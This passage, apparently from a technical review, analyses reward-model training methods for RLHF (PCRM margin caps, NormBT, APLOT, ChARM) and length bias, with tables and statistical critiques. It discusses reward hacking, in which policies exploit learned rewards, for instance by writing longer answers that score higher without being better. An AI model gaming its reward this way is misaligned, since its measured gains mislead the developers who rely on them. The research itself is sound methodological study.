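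That comparison is slightly unfair, because all the models were tested on the same pairs and would have got many of the same ones right. The gap expected from luck depends on how many pairs two models disagree on. If they disagree on 150 of the 750, one will typically get about 12 more right than the other by luck alone. For a gap of 12 to be significant at the usual 5% level, they could disagree on no more than 37 pairs. Two separately trained models that are right only 55% of the time are unlikely to agree that closely.

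For summarization, Zhou and colleagues used a random tenth of the 50,700 test pairs. With about 5,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.6 points, which is larger than the gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points. The safest conclusion is that the cap did not harm accuracy. This is still a useful result, since a constraint on the scores could easily have made the ranking worse.

### The ten settings

Zhou and colleagues also trained dialogue reward models with ten combinations of β1 and β3. The third column of this table shows the approximate cap for identical answers.

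| β1 | β3 | β1 + β3 | Accuracy, embeddings | Accuracy, length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | 7 | 54.79 | 55.87 |
| 10 | −5 | 5 | 55.73 | 55.87 |
| 10 | −7 | 3 | 53.92 | 55.33 |
| 10 | −9 | 1 | 52.26 | 51.60 |
| 20 | −13 | 7 | 53.73 | 55.33 |
| 20 | −15 | 5 | 56.53 | 55.73 |
| 20 | −17 | 3 | 54.80 | 55.47 |
| 20 | −19 | 1 | 55.20 | 55.20 |
| 30 | −25 | 5 | 54.80 | 55.60 |
| 40 | −35 | 5 | 55.60 | 55.07 |

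The accuracies they report as their main dialogue results, 56.53 and 55.87, are the highest in each column. They chose the settings from this table, so each main result is the best of ten tries, while the ordinary loss had one try. The ten embedding settings average 54.7, slightly below the ordinary loss's 54.93, and only four of them beat it.

Picking the best of several noisy results makes a method look better than it is. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best embedding setting lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of its column. Noise alone could therefore explain that setting's lead, though this doesn't prove that the differences are noise.

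The results slightly favour the published settings. With embeddings, the four combinations that add up to 5 average 55.7, compared with 54.1 for the other six. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a looser cap weakens control over the scores, while a tighter one interferes with the ranking. But accuracy doesn't change smoothly. With β1 at 20, it rises from 53.7 to 56.5 as β3 moves from −13 to −15, then falls to 54.8 at −17.

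The length-ratio results are steadier. Nine of the ten settings beat the ordinary loss, and the average is 55.1. But all ten are compared with the same ordinary model, so the results could also be due to that model happening to turn out poorly. Training several ordinary models from different random seeds would settle the question and take little compute.

Accuracy is also an odd way to choose the cap, because PCRM is supposed to correct the size of the margins and accuracy depends only on their sign.

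### Did the cap act on the dialogue data?

The plot of dialogue margins against similarity raises a more basic doubt, because its vertical axis ends at about 0.4 for both the ordinary model and the capped one, while the lowest resting margin in the published settings is about 2.5.

At a margin of 0.4, a cap of 4.98 weakens the push on a pair from 0.401 to 0.391, or by 2.5%. For a pair with an embedding similarity of 0.9, the reduction is 0.3%. Yet Zhou and colleagues report that their plot showed visibly fewer pairs with high similarity and wide margins under the cap. If the plot's axis covers most of the pairs, the formula can explain very little of that change. The change may instead come from ordinary variation between training runs, including which of the three saved models did best in validation.

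One would expect small margins from a reward model with 55% accuracy, since a margin of 0.4 already corresponds to a predicted probability of 60%. Such small margins also mean that the runaway scores described in the paper's introduction are hard to find in its dialogue data. The summarization plots are a better test because margins there reach 3 or 4, well above the resting margin for close pairs, so there were large margins for the cap to limit.

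### Policies trained against the capped reward

The case for PCRM depends more on how the trained policies perform. Zhou and colleagues trained policies against each reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with reference answers, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the policy won. For dialogue they also used PandaLM, a smaller model trained to judge pairs of answers. For summaries they used two automatic measures, ROUGE-L and BARTScore. ROUGE-L measures the word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. BARTScore uses a language model's log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

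| Policy | Dialogue, PandaLM | Dialogue, GPT-4 | Summaries, GPT-4 | ROUGE-L | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 65.75 | 55.77 | 41.83 | 22.93 | −6.31 |
| Ordinary loss | 72.73 | 60.13 | 70.53 | 25.10 | −5.17 |
| Random caps | 70.81 | 59.75 | 50.53 | 24.03 | −6.02 |
| One fixed cap | 69.34 | 60.71 | 52.21 | 24.87 | −6.09 |
| Length-ratio caps | 73.52 | 62.30 | 71.87 | 22.76 | −4.90 |
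| Embedding caps | 75.91 | 62.61 | 72.52 | 25.97 | −5.34 |

As judged by GPT-4, both versions of PCRM improved results on both tasks. On dialogue, the win rate rose by 2.2 points with length-ratio caps and 2.5 points with embedding caps. The evaluation used 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.7 points. The difference between two independent win rates would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so gains of about this size would often occur by chance. The uncertainty may be somewhat smaller because the policies answered the same prompts, but calculating it would require GPT-4's verdict on each prompt.

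The order is the same under PandaLM, with a gain of 3.2 points for embedding caps and 0.8 for length-ratio caps. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the PandaLM test at several sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are, and averaged three sets of answers at each. Embedding caps beat the ordinary loss at every temperature, and length-ratio caps did so at most of them, so the gains are less likely to be an accident of sampling. But all the answers in each comparison came from the same trained policies, so the repetition doesn't test whether a second training run would give the same result.

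On summarization, the GPT-4 win rate rose by 1.3 points with length-ratio caps and 2.0 points with embedding caps. Whether these gains are convincing depends on how many summaries GPT-4 judged, which is unclear from the paper. The standard error would be about 0.6 points with all 6,500 test posts and about 1.8 points with a tenth of them.

The automatic measures are less favourable. With length-ratio caps, ROUGE-L fell from 25.10 to 22.76, below even the score of the policy before PPO, though BARTScore improved. With embedding caps, ROUGE-L rose but BARTScore fell from −5.17 to −5.34. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the measures' weak correlation with human judgement, which is plausible because a good summary can use different words from the reference. However, they did not have humans judge the summaries, so the conclusion that quality improved rests on GPT-4.

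### The random and fixed caps

In the controls on summarization, the win rate fell from 70.53 to 50.53 with random caps and to 52.21 with a fixed cap. These drops are far too large to be sampling error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a cap works only if it is based on real information about the pair.

This conclusion is harder to accept because the paper does not give the values of the fixed and random caps. The embedding caps vary only from about 5 to 7. If the fixed cap was also in that range, every pair had nearly the same cap in both runs, yet one policy was 20 points behind the other. Such a large gap from such a small change suggests that PPO runs in this setup are highly variable, in which case gains of two points mean nothing. If the fixed cap was far outside that range, the runs differed in how tightly they constrained the margin, so the comparison provides little evidence about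 the value of similarity.

The results are quite consistent with a cap that was too low. Such a cap would shrink all the margins, and shrinking the reward has the same effect on the best policy as raising the drift penalty, so the policy would stay closer to where it started. For both controls, all three summarization measures lie between those of the policy before PPO and those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward. The fixed cap's win rate, for instance, is about a third of the way from the first to the second. The two controls also rank test pairs almost as well as the ordinary model, at 71.70% against 72.20%, so it isn't obvious that they learned a worse order of preference. On dialogue, GPT-4 judged the controls to be about as good as the ordinary loss, which also fits, because the margins there were already small and a low cap would have had little to shrink.

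If this explanation is right, a smaller drift penalty would have recovered most of the loss. Zhou and colleagues don't report how far each policy moved from its starting point, so the explanation is still a guess. The same problem affects the comparison between PCRM and the ordinary training loss, because a cap changes the overall size of the rewards as well as their pattern. A developer has to control for the size before crediting the pattern. Best-of-N selection would have been a useful extra test of these reward models because it ignores the size of the scores, but Zhou and colleagues used only PPO to optimize policies against them.

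The results also omit the length of the policies' answers and a gold-reward curve, both of which bear directly on reward hacking. If a policy learned to write more, GPT-4 may have preferred its answers for that reason, and a higher win rate would then reflect length bias. A gold-reward curve would show whether the learned reward and true quality diverge later in training, or less sharply, when the reward model is trained with caps. A single win rate at the end of training can't show this, because a policy may score better by exploiting the reward model less or because training happened to stop at a better point.

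### Setting the cap on other data

Zhou and colleagues leave open how to find the right range of caps for a new dataset and whether other kinds of prior information would work as well. They would prefer to learn the constraint from data rather than set it by hand.

Their constants certainly don't carry over to another encoder. The OpenAI embedding model mentioned earlier gave an average angular similarity of 0.54 on one preference dataset. With β1 = 20 and β3 = −15, that would produce a cap of about 22 and a resting margin of 11. No ordinary training run would reach that margin, so the constraint would have no effect.

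A developer can instead start from the margins that seem reasonable and work backwards. Let R₁ be the desired resting margin for identical answers and R₀ the desired resting margin at some lower similarity s₀. Ignoring β2, which is tiny, the formula gives

β1 = 2(R₀ − R₁) / (1/s₀ − 1)

β3 = 2R₁ − β1.

Suppose the median similarity in a dataset is 0.93, and the developer wants the margin to settle at 0.5 (62% confidence) for near-identical answers and at 3 (95%) for the median pair. This gives β1 ≈ 66 and β3 ≈ −65. The cap would need testing because it is much steeper than any of the ten settings above, where β1 never exceeds 40. It would also be a bad choice for code or mathematics.

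A useful check before training with a cap is to score the training pairs with an ordinary reward model and count those whose margin exceeds half their cap, since the cap would reduce only those margins. If there are hardly any such pairs, as seems likely for the dialogue data above, the capped model should be almost the same as the ordinary one, and any large difference in the results needs another explanation.

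### Later work

No other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments, although Zhou and colleagues released their code. The clearest successor is *LRHP*, from the same laboratory, in which Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) pursue the idea of a learned constraint. They trained a model on about 849,000 comparison pairs to represent what distinguishes a chosen answer from a rejected one. They then labelled 3,200 pairs by hand for the size of the preference, on a four-point scale, and used 3,000 of them to train the model to predict it. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.604 with human labels.

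They present the predicted margin as better than rules such as the length ratio, and cite PCRM as an example of such rules. They don't test that claim directly, because their experiments include no version of PCRM. Their method builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses one fixed margin for all pairs, so SimPO is the closest comparison. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the predicted margins raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.5% to 43.8%. The gain was smaller after correcting for answer length, from 44.7% to 45.6%.

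Wang and colleagues also subtract the predicted margin from the actual one, which makes it a minimum for the chosen answer's lead rather than a cap. A pair with a trivial difference then has a small required margin, but its actual margin can still grow without limit. Other recent work on reward models also sets minimum margins. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the margin of a weaker preference is a lower bound for that of a stronger one, and *APLOT* (2025) points out that a larger required margin keeps pushing the scores apart for longer.

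A third option reduces the influence of close pairs without limiting their margins. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. The weight is 1 if both answers have the same quality label, such as "good", 3 if their labels are one level apart, and 10 if one answer is good and the other bad. This resembles PCRM, but it relies on judgements of quality, so two differently worded answers of equal merit count as close, while a correct proof and its flawed copy don't. However, it has no resting margin, because a lower weight only slows the growth of the margin on a single pair.

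Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), the group that developed PCRM, later built a benchmark that examines what reward models represent internally, including how verbose an answer is. Their paper, *Probing Preference Representations*, cites PCRM, but its main comparison covers publicly available reward models and the language models they were trained from, none of which were trained with a cap. *One Bias After Another* found that length bias persisted in five current high-quality reward models despite earlier attempts to remove it.

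## Giving similar pairs more weight or a larger required margin

A cap keeps the scores of similar answers close together. This is a mistake when one answer is a correct program and the other is a copy with one wrong variable. Several groups have proposed making the reward model learn more from similar pairs. Some multiply the pair's loss by a weight, and others set a required margin, which is the minimum amount by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's.

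### Required margins from human ratings

Meta used required margins in 2023 to train the reward models for Llama 2, its family of open language models. The developers turned the annotators' grade for each preference into a required margin M, which was larger when the preference was clearer. As Xie and colleagues set out the method, the loss for a pair is

−ln σ(m − M).

Requiring a margin of M changes the gradient weight to 1 − σ(m − M). With M = 1, a pair with a margin of 1 gets a weight of 0.5, the same as an ordinary pair with a margin of 0, so its margin grows faster. With M = 3, a margin that moves freely reaches 6 in about a sixteenth of the time it takes under the ordinary loss.

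Xie and colleagues tested the idea on Unified-Feedback, a collection of comparison pairs from several open datasets, using the difference between the two answers' ratings as M. The average score on RewardBench fell from 72.25 to 71.23 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 75.24 to 74.15 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tried multiplying the loss by the rating difference, which gave 72.53 with Gemma and 74.84 with Llama. They suspect that the reward models overfitted to noisy ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also multiplies the loss, using its weights of 1, 3 and 10, an approach adapted from an earlier reward model whose developers had GPT-4o grade the gaps between answers.

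### Restraining all pairs alike

Other methods limit the scores without considering how similar the answers are. With label smoothing, where α is the share of labels treated as wrong, the loss is

−(1 − α) · ln σ(m) − α · ln σ(−m).

With label smoothing, the loss on each pair is lowest when the margin m equals ln((1 − α)/α), which is 2.2 at the α = 0.1 that Xie and colleagues used. RewardBench averages fell to 69.95 for the Gemma model and 74.39 for the Llama model. Xie and colleagues argue that smoothing weakens all updates, including the already small updates on close pairs. The reasoning scores only partly support this, since Gemma's fell by 3.1 points and Llama's rose by 0.8.

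In 2025, Jiwoo Hong and colleagues proposed batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which adds a penalty that draws the sum of the scores in a batch towards zero. Xie and colleagues describe it as a way to suppress extreme scores. The penalty doesn't limit any particular margin, since scores of 5 and −5 also sum to zero, so any effect on margins must be indirect. In Xie and colleagues' test with Gemma, it left the average almost unchanged at 72.23 and lowered the reasoning score by a point. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a multimodal reward model, tests a related penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair, with weights from 0 to 0.1, and uses no such penalty by default.

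A newer approach limits the margin through a prior belief about the annotator's choice. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) give the reward model N example comparisons along with the pair it has to judge. A penalty of weight λ/N discourages it from moving far from a uniform prior, which treats every probability of preferring the first answer as equally plausible. Their formula for the best probability implies that the margin settles at ln(1 + N/λ), which for λ = 0.1 is 2.4 with one example and 5.1 with sixteen. The limit rises with the number of examples of the annotator's taste, but for a given number it is the same for two answers that differ by a comma as for any other pair.

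### Why close pairs produce small updates

How far a pair moves the model's parameters depends on both its gradient weight and how sensitive the margin is to those parameters. Xie and colleagues show that this sensitivity is low for close pairs.

The simplest part of the model to analyse is the score layer, where the margin is w · (h_a − h_b). If d is the distance between the two answers' vectors, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w has size

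(1 − σ(m)) · d.

In the layers below, a change in a parameter moves both vectors. If the answers are similar, the vectors tend to move in similar ways, so much of the effect on the margin cancels out. Xie and colleagues assume that the difference between the two responses is at most L · d, for some constant L. The gradient for the whole model then has a size of at most

(1 − σ(m)) · d · √(1 + L²‖w‖²).

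The formula is an upper bound, so it guarantees small updates for very close pairs but doesn't guarantee large updates for distant ones. Xie and colleagues therefore measured the gradients and found that, among pairs with nearly the same margin, the gradient grew with distance. The correlation between d and the full sensitivity was 0.93 for Gemma. For Llama it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

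Suppose the vectors are 40 units apart for a safety pair and 4 units apart for a coding pair, and the reward model gives equal scores within each pair. Both pairs have a gradient weight of 0.5, but their score-layer gradients are 20 and 2. The margins' growth differs even more, because one step of gradient descent changes a pair's own margin in proportion to the square of its sensitivity. If sensitivity is proportional to distance, the coding pair's margin will grow about a hundred times more slowly than the safety pair's.

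This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' plots, which show similar pairs with wide margins. But they measured similarity with BERT, a separate encoder, and two answers that are close together in BERT's representations may be far apart in the reward model's.

### NormBT

Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, multiplies the ordinary loss for each pair by

weight = μ / (d + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. After each batch, the training code updates the average:

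new μ = 0.9 · old μ + 0.1 · mean distance in the batch.

If μ is 20, the safety pair above gets a weight of 0.5 and the coding pair a weight of 5, so both score-layer gradients become 10. The coding pair's margin still grows only about a tenth as fast, because the weight cancels only one of the two factors of d. The code treats the weight as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by moving the two vectors apart.

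The running average, μ, accounts for drift in the distances during training. Without it, Gemma's average RewardBench score dropped to 67.78, well below its score with the ordinary loss. However, Xie and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, where scaling the loss also scales each step. If distances are typically around 20, removing μ makes every step about twenty times smaller, so the drop may have come from a learning rate that was too low.

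They trained each base model on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and, separately, on 80,000 curated pairs from a version of Skywork that doesn't overlap with RewardBench.

| Base model and data | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
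| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

NormBT has the higher average in all four settings. Its scores on reasoning, where the answers lie closest together, improve by 5.3 points on average, and reasoning accounts for the entire gain in the first setting. In the fourth setting, scores for chat and safety fall by 2.2 and 1.1 points. The published baseline average of 75.24 in the second setting appears to be an error, since the four category scores behind it average 74.70. Using 74.70 would raise NormBT's gain in that setting from 1.7 to 2.3 points.

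A second experiment repeated the comparison with 40,000 pairs and five random seeds for each loss. The average rose from 68.15 to 69.62, with a reported uncertainty of 0.61 points, and the reasoning score rose from 65.34 to 70.50, with a reported uncertainty of 2.13 points. If these are standard errors, each gain is about 2.4 times its uncertainty, which is borderline with so few seeds.

The RewardBench pairs on which the two reward models disagreed provide better evidence for the proposed mechanism. NormBT's extra correct answers were concentrated among pairs with small distances, as the theory predicts. Results are less clear on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark built around subtle differences. Overall accuracy rose from 57.87% to 58.98% and mathematics accuracy from 54.04% to 55.81%, but code accuracy went from 50.19% to 50.05%. Both reward models therefore performed at about chance on the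 code pairs, and the extra weight on close pairs didn't help there.

### Distance, cosine similarity and best-of-N

Measuring closeness by cosine similarity instead of distance lowered Gemma's average from 73.57 to 71.88, slightly below its average with the ordinary loss. Averaging the vectors over all tokens before measuring the distance lowered it more, to 69.68. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that only the distance between the last-token vectors appears in the gradient. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a pair can have a high cosine and still get a large update.

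NormBT uses similarity inside the reward model as a proxy for how much training signal a pair receives, while PCRM uses similarity between texts as a proxy for how much their quality can differ. If someone has already measured text similarity to set a cap, using the same numbers in NormBT therefore wouldn't correct the imbalance in the updates, and length ratio would be an even worse substitute.

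Xie and colleagues also ran best-of-N selection on 1,000 held-out prompts, with up to 402 answers per prompt. Reward models trained with NormBT selected answers with higher gold scores than those trained with the ordinary loss, required margins or label smoothing. Adding NormBT to each of the other methods also improved results, with the largest gain for label smoothing. The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact values. The gains come from changes in how the models rank answers, not in the scale of their rewards. But the gold scores came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the training pairs. If the labels in that dataset favour longer answers, the gold scores probably do too, so the test can't show that NormBT reduces length bias. Xie and colleagues didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning, which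 they acknowledge would be a fuller test.

### APLOT and the optimal transport step

*APLOT* raises the required margin for difficult pairs. It aims to set a large margin when two answers have similar meanings and the reward model scores them almost equally, and a small margin when the model already scores the chosen answer clearly higher. It needs no human ratings of the difference between the answers.

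The calculation covers a whole batch of N pairs. For every chosen answer i and every rejected answer j, including answers to different prompts, it computes a cost:

C_ij = 0.5 · S_ij + 0.5 · (1 − σ(r_i − r_j)).

S_ij is the cosine similarity between the reward model's vectors for the two answers, and r_i and r_j are their scores. The loss is high when the answers are similar and the chosen one scores only slightly higher than the rejected one, or no higher.

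The next step is optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. Each chosen answer has a share of 1/N to distribute among the rejected answers, and each rejected answer must receive 1/N in total. The plan T minimizes the total cost minus 0.1 times the plan's entropy, a term that encourages it to spread the shares out. The required margin for pair i is then the cost of distributing its share:

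M_i = Σ_j T_ij · C_ij.

This design appears to work against its aim. When a pair's two answers are similar, matching them has a high cost. The plan favours low-cost matches, so it matches the chosen answer with rejected answers to other prompts instead.

A small calculation, which is not in the paper but uses its published formula, shows how large the effect is. Take a batch of two pairs, and suppose that every chosen answer scores 1.4 points lower than every rejected one. The answers within each pair are almost identical, with a cosine of 1, while answers to different prompts have a cosine of −0.2. Matching a pair's own answers then costs 0.9, and matching across pairs costs 0.3. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the plan assigns e^(−6), or about 0.0025, times as much to a pair's own match as to the cross-pair match. Each chosen answer has a share of 0.5, so

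M = 0.0012 · 0.9 + 0.4988 · 0.3 ≈ 0.151.

Now suppose the answers within each pair differ as much as answers to different prompts do. All four costs are then 0.3, and M = 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.150. Near-identical answers therefore have almost the same required margin as very different ones. If just one pair has similar answers, its margin rises only to 0.164.

The required margins also shrink as the batch grows, because each chosen answer distributes only 1/N and no cost exceeds 1. With the paper's batch size of 128, M would be less than 0.008, too small to noticeably change the loss. The released code may compute the plan on smaller batches or scale it differently, but multiplying all the margins by the same number wouldn't widen the relative gap between 0.151 and 0.150.

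The paper also tests a simpler version, PointMargin, which adds up the costs for each chosen answer without a transport plan. In the two-pair example, this gives 1.2 for near-identical answers and 0.6 for different ones, as intended. In the paper's tests, PointMargin trained faster than the ordinary loss but slower than the transport version. If the published formulas match the code, the transport version's faster training is unlikely to come from larger margins for similar pairs.

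### APLOT's results

The largest reported gain comes from a Gemma 2B reward model trained with APLOT on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. Its RewardBench average is 74.1, compared with 64.5 for the ordinary loss. But the researchers copied all their baseline figures from a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues, so part of the gap may come from differences in training. Xie and colleagues trained five ordinary models from the same base model on the same number of Unified-Feedback pairs, and these averaged 68.15. APLOT's category scores also average 73.2, not the published 74.1.

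APLOT's big advantage was on safety, where it scored 80.8 and the ordinary loss scored 59.9. This is unexpected because safety answers tend to lie far apart. On reasoning, APLOT scored 72.2, slightly below the 72.7 for a fixed required margin of 1 on every pair. In a larger test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with APLOT on the Skywork pairs averaged 92.1. What appears to be an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size averaged 91.8, but it did better on reasoning, with 96.5 against APLOT's 94.2.

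The best-of-N results are more encouraging. The researchers sampled answers to 300 prompts from two Qwen models and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork as the gold judge. With APLOT, the gold score kept rising up to a divergence of 5 nats, or about 400 answers per prompt. With several baselines, it levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats, or about 19 answers. This is direct evidence of less reward hacking under heavier selection, although the gold judge and the training data come from the same developers, so the judge may share the data's biases.

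The researchers also trained a policy with PPO and evaluated it on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Policy | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before PPO | 55.68 |
| PPO with Skywork's reward model | 56.94 |
| PPO with APLOT's reward model | 58.55 |

The APLOT policy did better than the Skywork policy on seven of the nine benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have known correct answers, so the gains can't be due only to a judge's preference for long replies. However, the two reward models may differ in more than their loss functions, and the evaluation doesn't track the learned reward against a gold reward during training.

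### Required margins from the model's own probabilities

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, a paper on role-playing dialogue, derive the required margin from the reward model's ability to predict text. They call it the act-adaptive margin:

M = ln P(chosen answer) − ln P(rejected answer).

P is the probability that the reward model's text-generating layer gives to an answer. M is largest when this layer gives the chosen answer a much higher probability than the rejected one, and it is negative when the rejected answer is more probable. When both answers have the same score, a pair with M = 2 has a gradient weight of 0.88, and a pair with M = −2 has a weight of 0.12. The method therefore gives less weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the layer's probabilities. A second term in the loss trains the model to keep predicting text well.

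The published formula sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so M would depend heavily on length. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a chosen answer that is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one gives an M of about −40, and the pair has almost no influence. If the chosen answer is 40 tokens shorter, M is about +40 and the pair has the maximum influence. This would strongly favour short answers unless the code averages over tokens.

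On RewardBench, the act-adaptive margin raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 87.4 to 90.5 and its reasoning score from 88.0 to 94.8. Margins that GPT-4o assigned to each pair raised the average only to 88.2. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, the act-adaptive margin raised the average from 66.8 to 68.1, but while the coding score rose by 7.2 points, the mathematics score fell by 10.7.

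A higher reasoning score alone is weak evidence that close pairs needed more training signal. Reasoning scores rose when NormBT put more weight on close pairs, but they also rose when Fang and colleagues favoured pairs that the model already ranked with confidence, and when a fixed margin applied to every pair. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, limiting the size of each gradient was enough to raise Gemma's reasoning score by 2.6 points.

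### Choosing between a cap and extra weight

The choice depends mainly on how reliable the labels on close pairs are. If labels on a certain kind of close pair are correct with probability q, the ordinary loss, averaged over many such labels, is lowest at a margin of ln(q/(1 − q)). This margin is 2.9 when the answers differ by one decisive error and q is 0.95, but 0.2 when the difference is trivial and q is 0.55. A cap with a low resting margin suits the trivial pairs, because the reward model might otherwise memorize individual labels and end up with margins far above 0.2.

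Extra weight helps when labels are reliable. At a margin of zero, each label pushes with a strength of 0.5 in the right or wrong direction. If a label is correct with probability q, the average push in the right direction is q − 0.5, which is 0.45 for the decisive errors but only 0.05 for the trivial differences. Multiplying the loss by 5 makes both the average push and the random variation around it five times larger, so for trivial differences the developer mostly amplifies noise.

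A required margin also makes the reward model overconfident when labels are unreliable. With q = 0.55 and M = 1, the margin that minimises the expected loss rises from 0.20 to 0.37, so the model predicts the annotator's choice with 59% confidence when the correct figure is 55%. A weight that applies equally to correct and incorrect labels leaves the loss-minimising margin at 0.20.

Xie and colleagues warn that NormBT may amplify noise in datasets with many near-duplicates or unreliable labels. Apart from the tiny ε, nothing limits the weight. If the average distance is 20, a pair with a distance of 0.1 has a weight of 200. Its score-layer gradient is no larger than that of any other pair with the same margin, but a one-comma difference has as much influence on the parameters as a safety violation. If longer answers usually win among these near-duplicates, NormBT could strengthen length bias.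 Removing near-duplicates before training, or limiting the weight to 5 or 10, would reduce this risk.

Published estimates of label noise vary widely between datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels:

| Dataset | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% |
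| UltraFeedback | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 38.97% |
| SHP | 47.77% |

These figures are a reason for caution about giving close pairs extra weight in HH-RLHF and SHP. But they cover all labels, not just those on close pairs, and an automatic tool may flag a correct label because the case is difficult. A sample of close pairs that people have read and judged is a better guide.

Pan and colleagues also use optimal transport, but to leave out suspicious labels. They match the rated answers to the reward model's predictions, favouring matches between answers with similar embeddings and similar ratings. The method can leave a set share of the data unmatched, so it drops the cases that match worst. This works when similar answers deserve similar ratings. A correct program and its flawed copy deserve different ratings, so the method could discard the labels that NormBT tries to learn from.

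A developer can combine these methods, because NormBT changes how quickly the reward model learns a pair and PCRM changes the margin at which the pair settles. Multiplying the whole PCRM loss by NormBT's weight would leave the final margin at half the cap but move close pairs towards it sooner. Adding a required margin M to the PCRM loss would raise the final margin by M/2, so with a cap of 5 and M = 1, it would settle at 3. Neither combination distinguishes a decisive error from a trivial difference, so the cap would still need to be higher for code and mathematics.

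The closest existing test of combining extra weight with a limit on the margin uses NormBT with label smoothing, which gives every pair a target margin of 2.2, close to the 2.5 that PCRM gives identical answers. With Gemma, the combination averaged 73.46 on RewardBench, almost the same as NormBT alone and 3.5 points above label smoothing alone. This suggests that the two methods can work together without reducing accuracy.

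No published study appears to compare PCRM with NormBT or APLOT, and neither of those later papers cites PCRM. A useful comparison would separate close pairs that differ trivially from those where one response contains a decisive error, then measure the accuracy and margins of models trained with each loss on both groups. A cap should keep margins small on the trivial pairs, and extra weight should improve accuracy on the pairs with decisive errors.

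## Removing the reward for length itself

A cap based on the length ratio limits a pair's margin in the same way whichever answer is longer. An invented example, not from Zhou and colleagues' paper but using their formula, shows that this does little about length bias. In every comparison pair, one answer is twice as long as the other. Annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time, and the reward model can detect only length. It can therefore learn only a single number d, the amount by which the longer answer outscores the shorter one.

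Under the ordinary loss, the average over all pairs is

−0.6 · ln σ(d) − 0.4 · ln σ(−d).

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, or d = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. For a length ratio of 0.5, the PCRM cap is about 15, and adding it lowers d by less than a millionth. Even the tightest length-ratio cap in the published settings, 4.99, would lower d only to 0.39. Length bias can persist under these caps because they restrain wide margins, and the bias can be a narrow margin that recurs in every pair.

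Even a small reward margin d in favour of the longer answer can have a large effect on the policy. *A Long Way to Go* uses a drift penalty of β = 0.04 in its standard PPO runs. With that penalty and d = ln 1.5 (about 0.41), the best policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by e^(d/β) = 1.5^25, or about 25,000. To reduce length bias, a method has to reduce d, so it must take account of which answer is longer.

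### How much of the reward gain comes from length

*A Long Way to Go* uses its 20-token length buckets to measure how much of the reward gain comes from longer answers. It averages the change in reward across buckets, weighted by the number of answers in each, to get the gain among answers of about the same length.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Gain at the same length | Share not due to length |
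|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, long-form questions | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| StackExchange, technical questions | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD, machine-generated dialogues | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it. Tripling the drift penalty kept the average length down to 120 tokens, and the share rose to 15.1%, which is still small. The StackExchange answers started close to the length limit, so they could gain less from getting longer.

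The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. The policy trained on this formula won 56% of comparisons with the starting model on WebGPT, 59% on StackExchange and 64% on RLCD, as judged by AI annotators. Policies trained on real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. With 500 test prompts per dataset, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two sets of results are indistinguishable.

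The AI annotators did not seem to favour answers just for being long. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, these won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though they were longer than the length-trained policy's answers. The researchers hypothesize that the drift penalty discourages padding by repetition, so the policy has to reach the target by writing more descriptively. Consistent with this, the length-trained policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD without the drift penalty.

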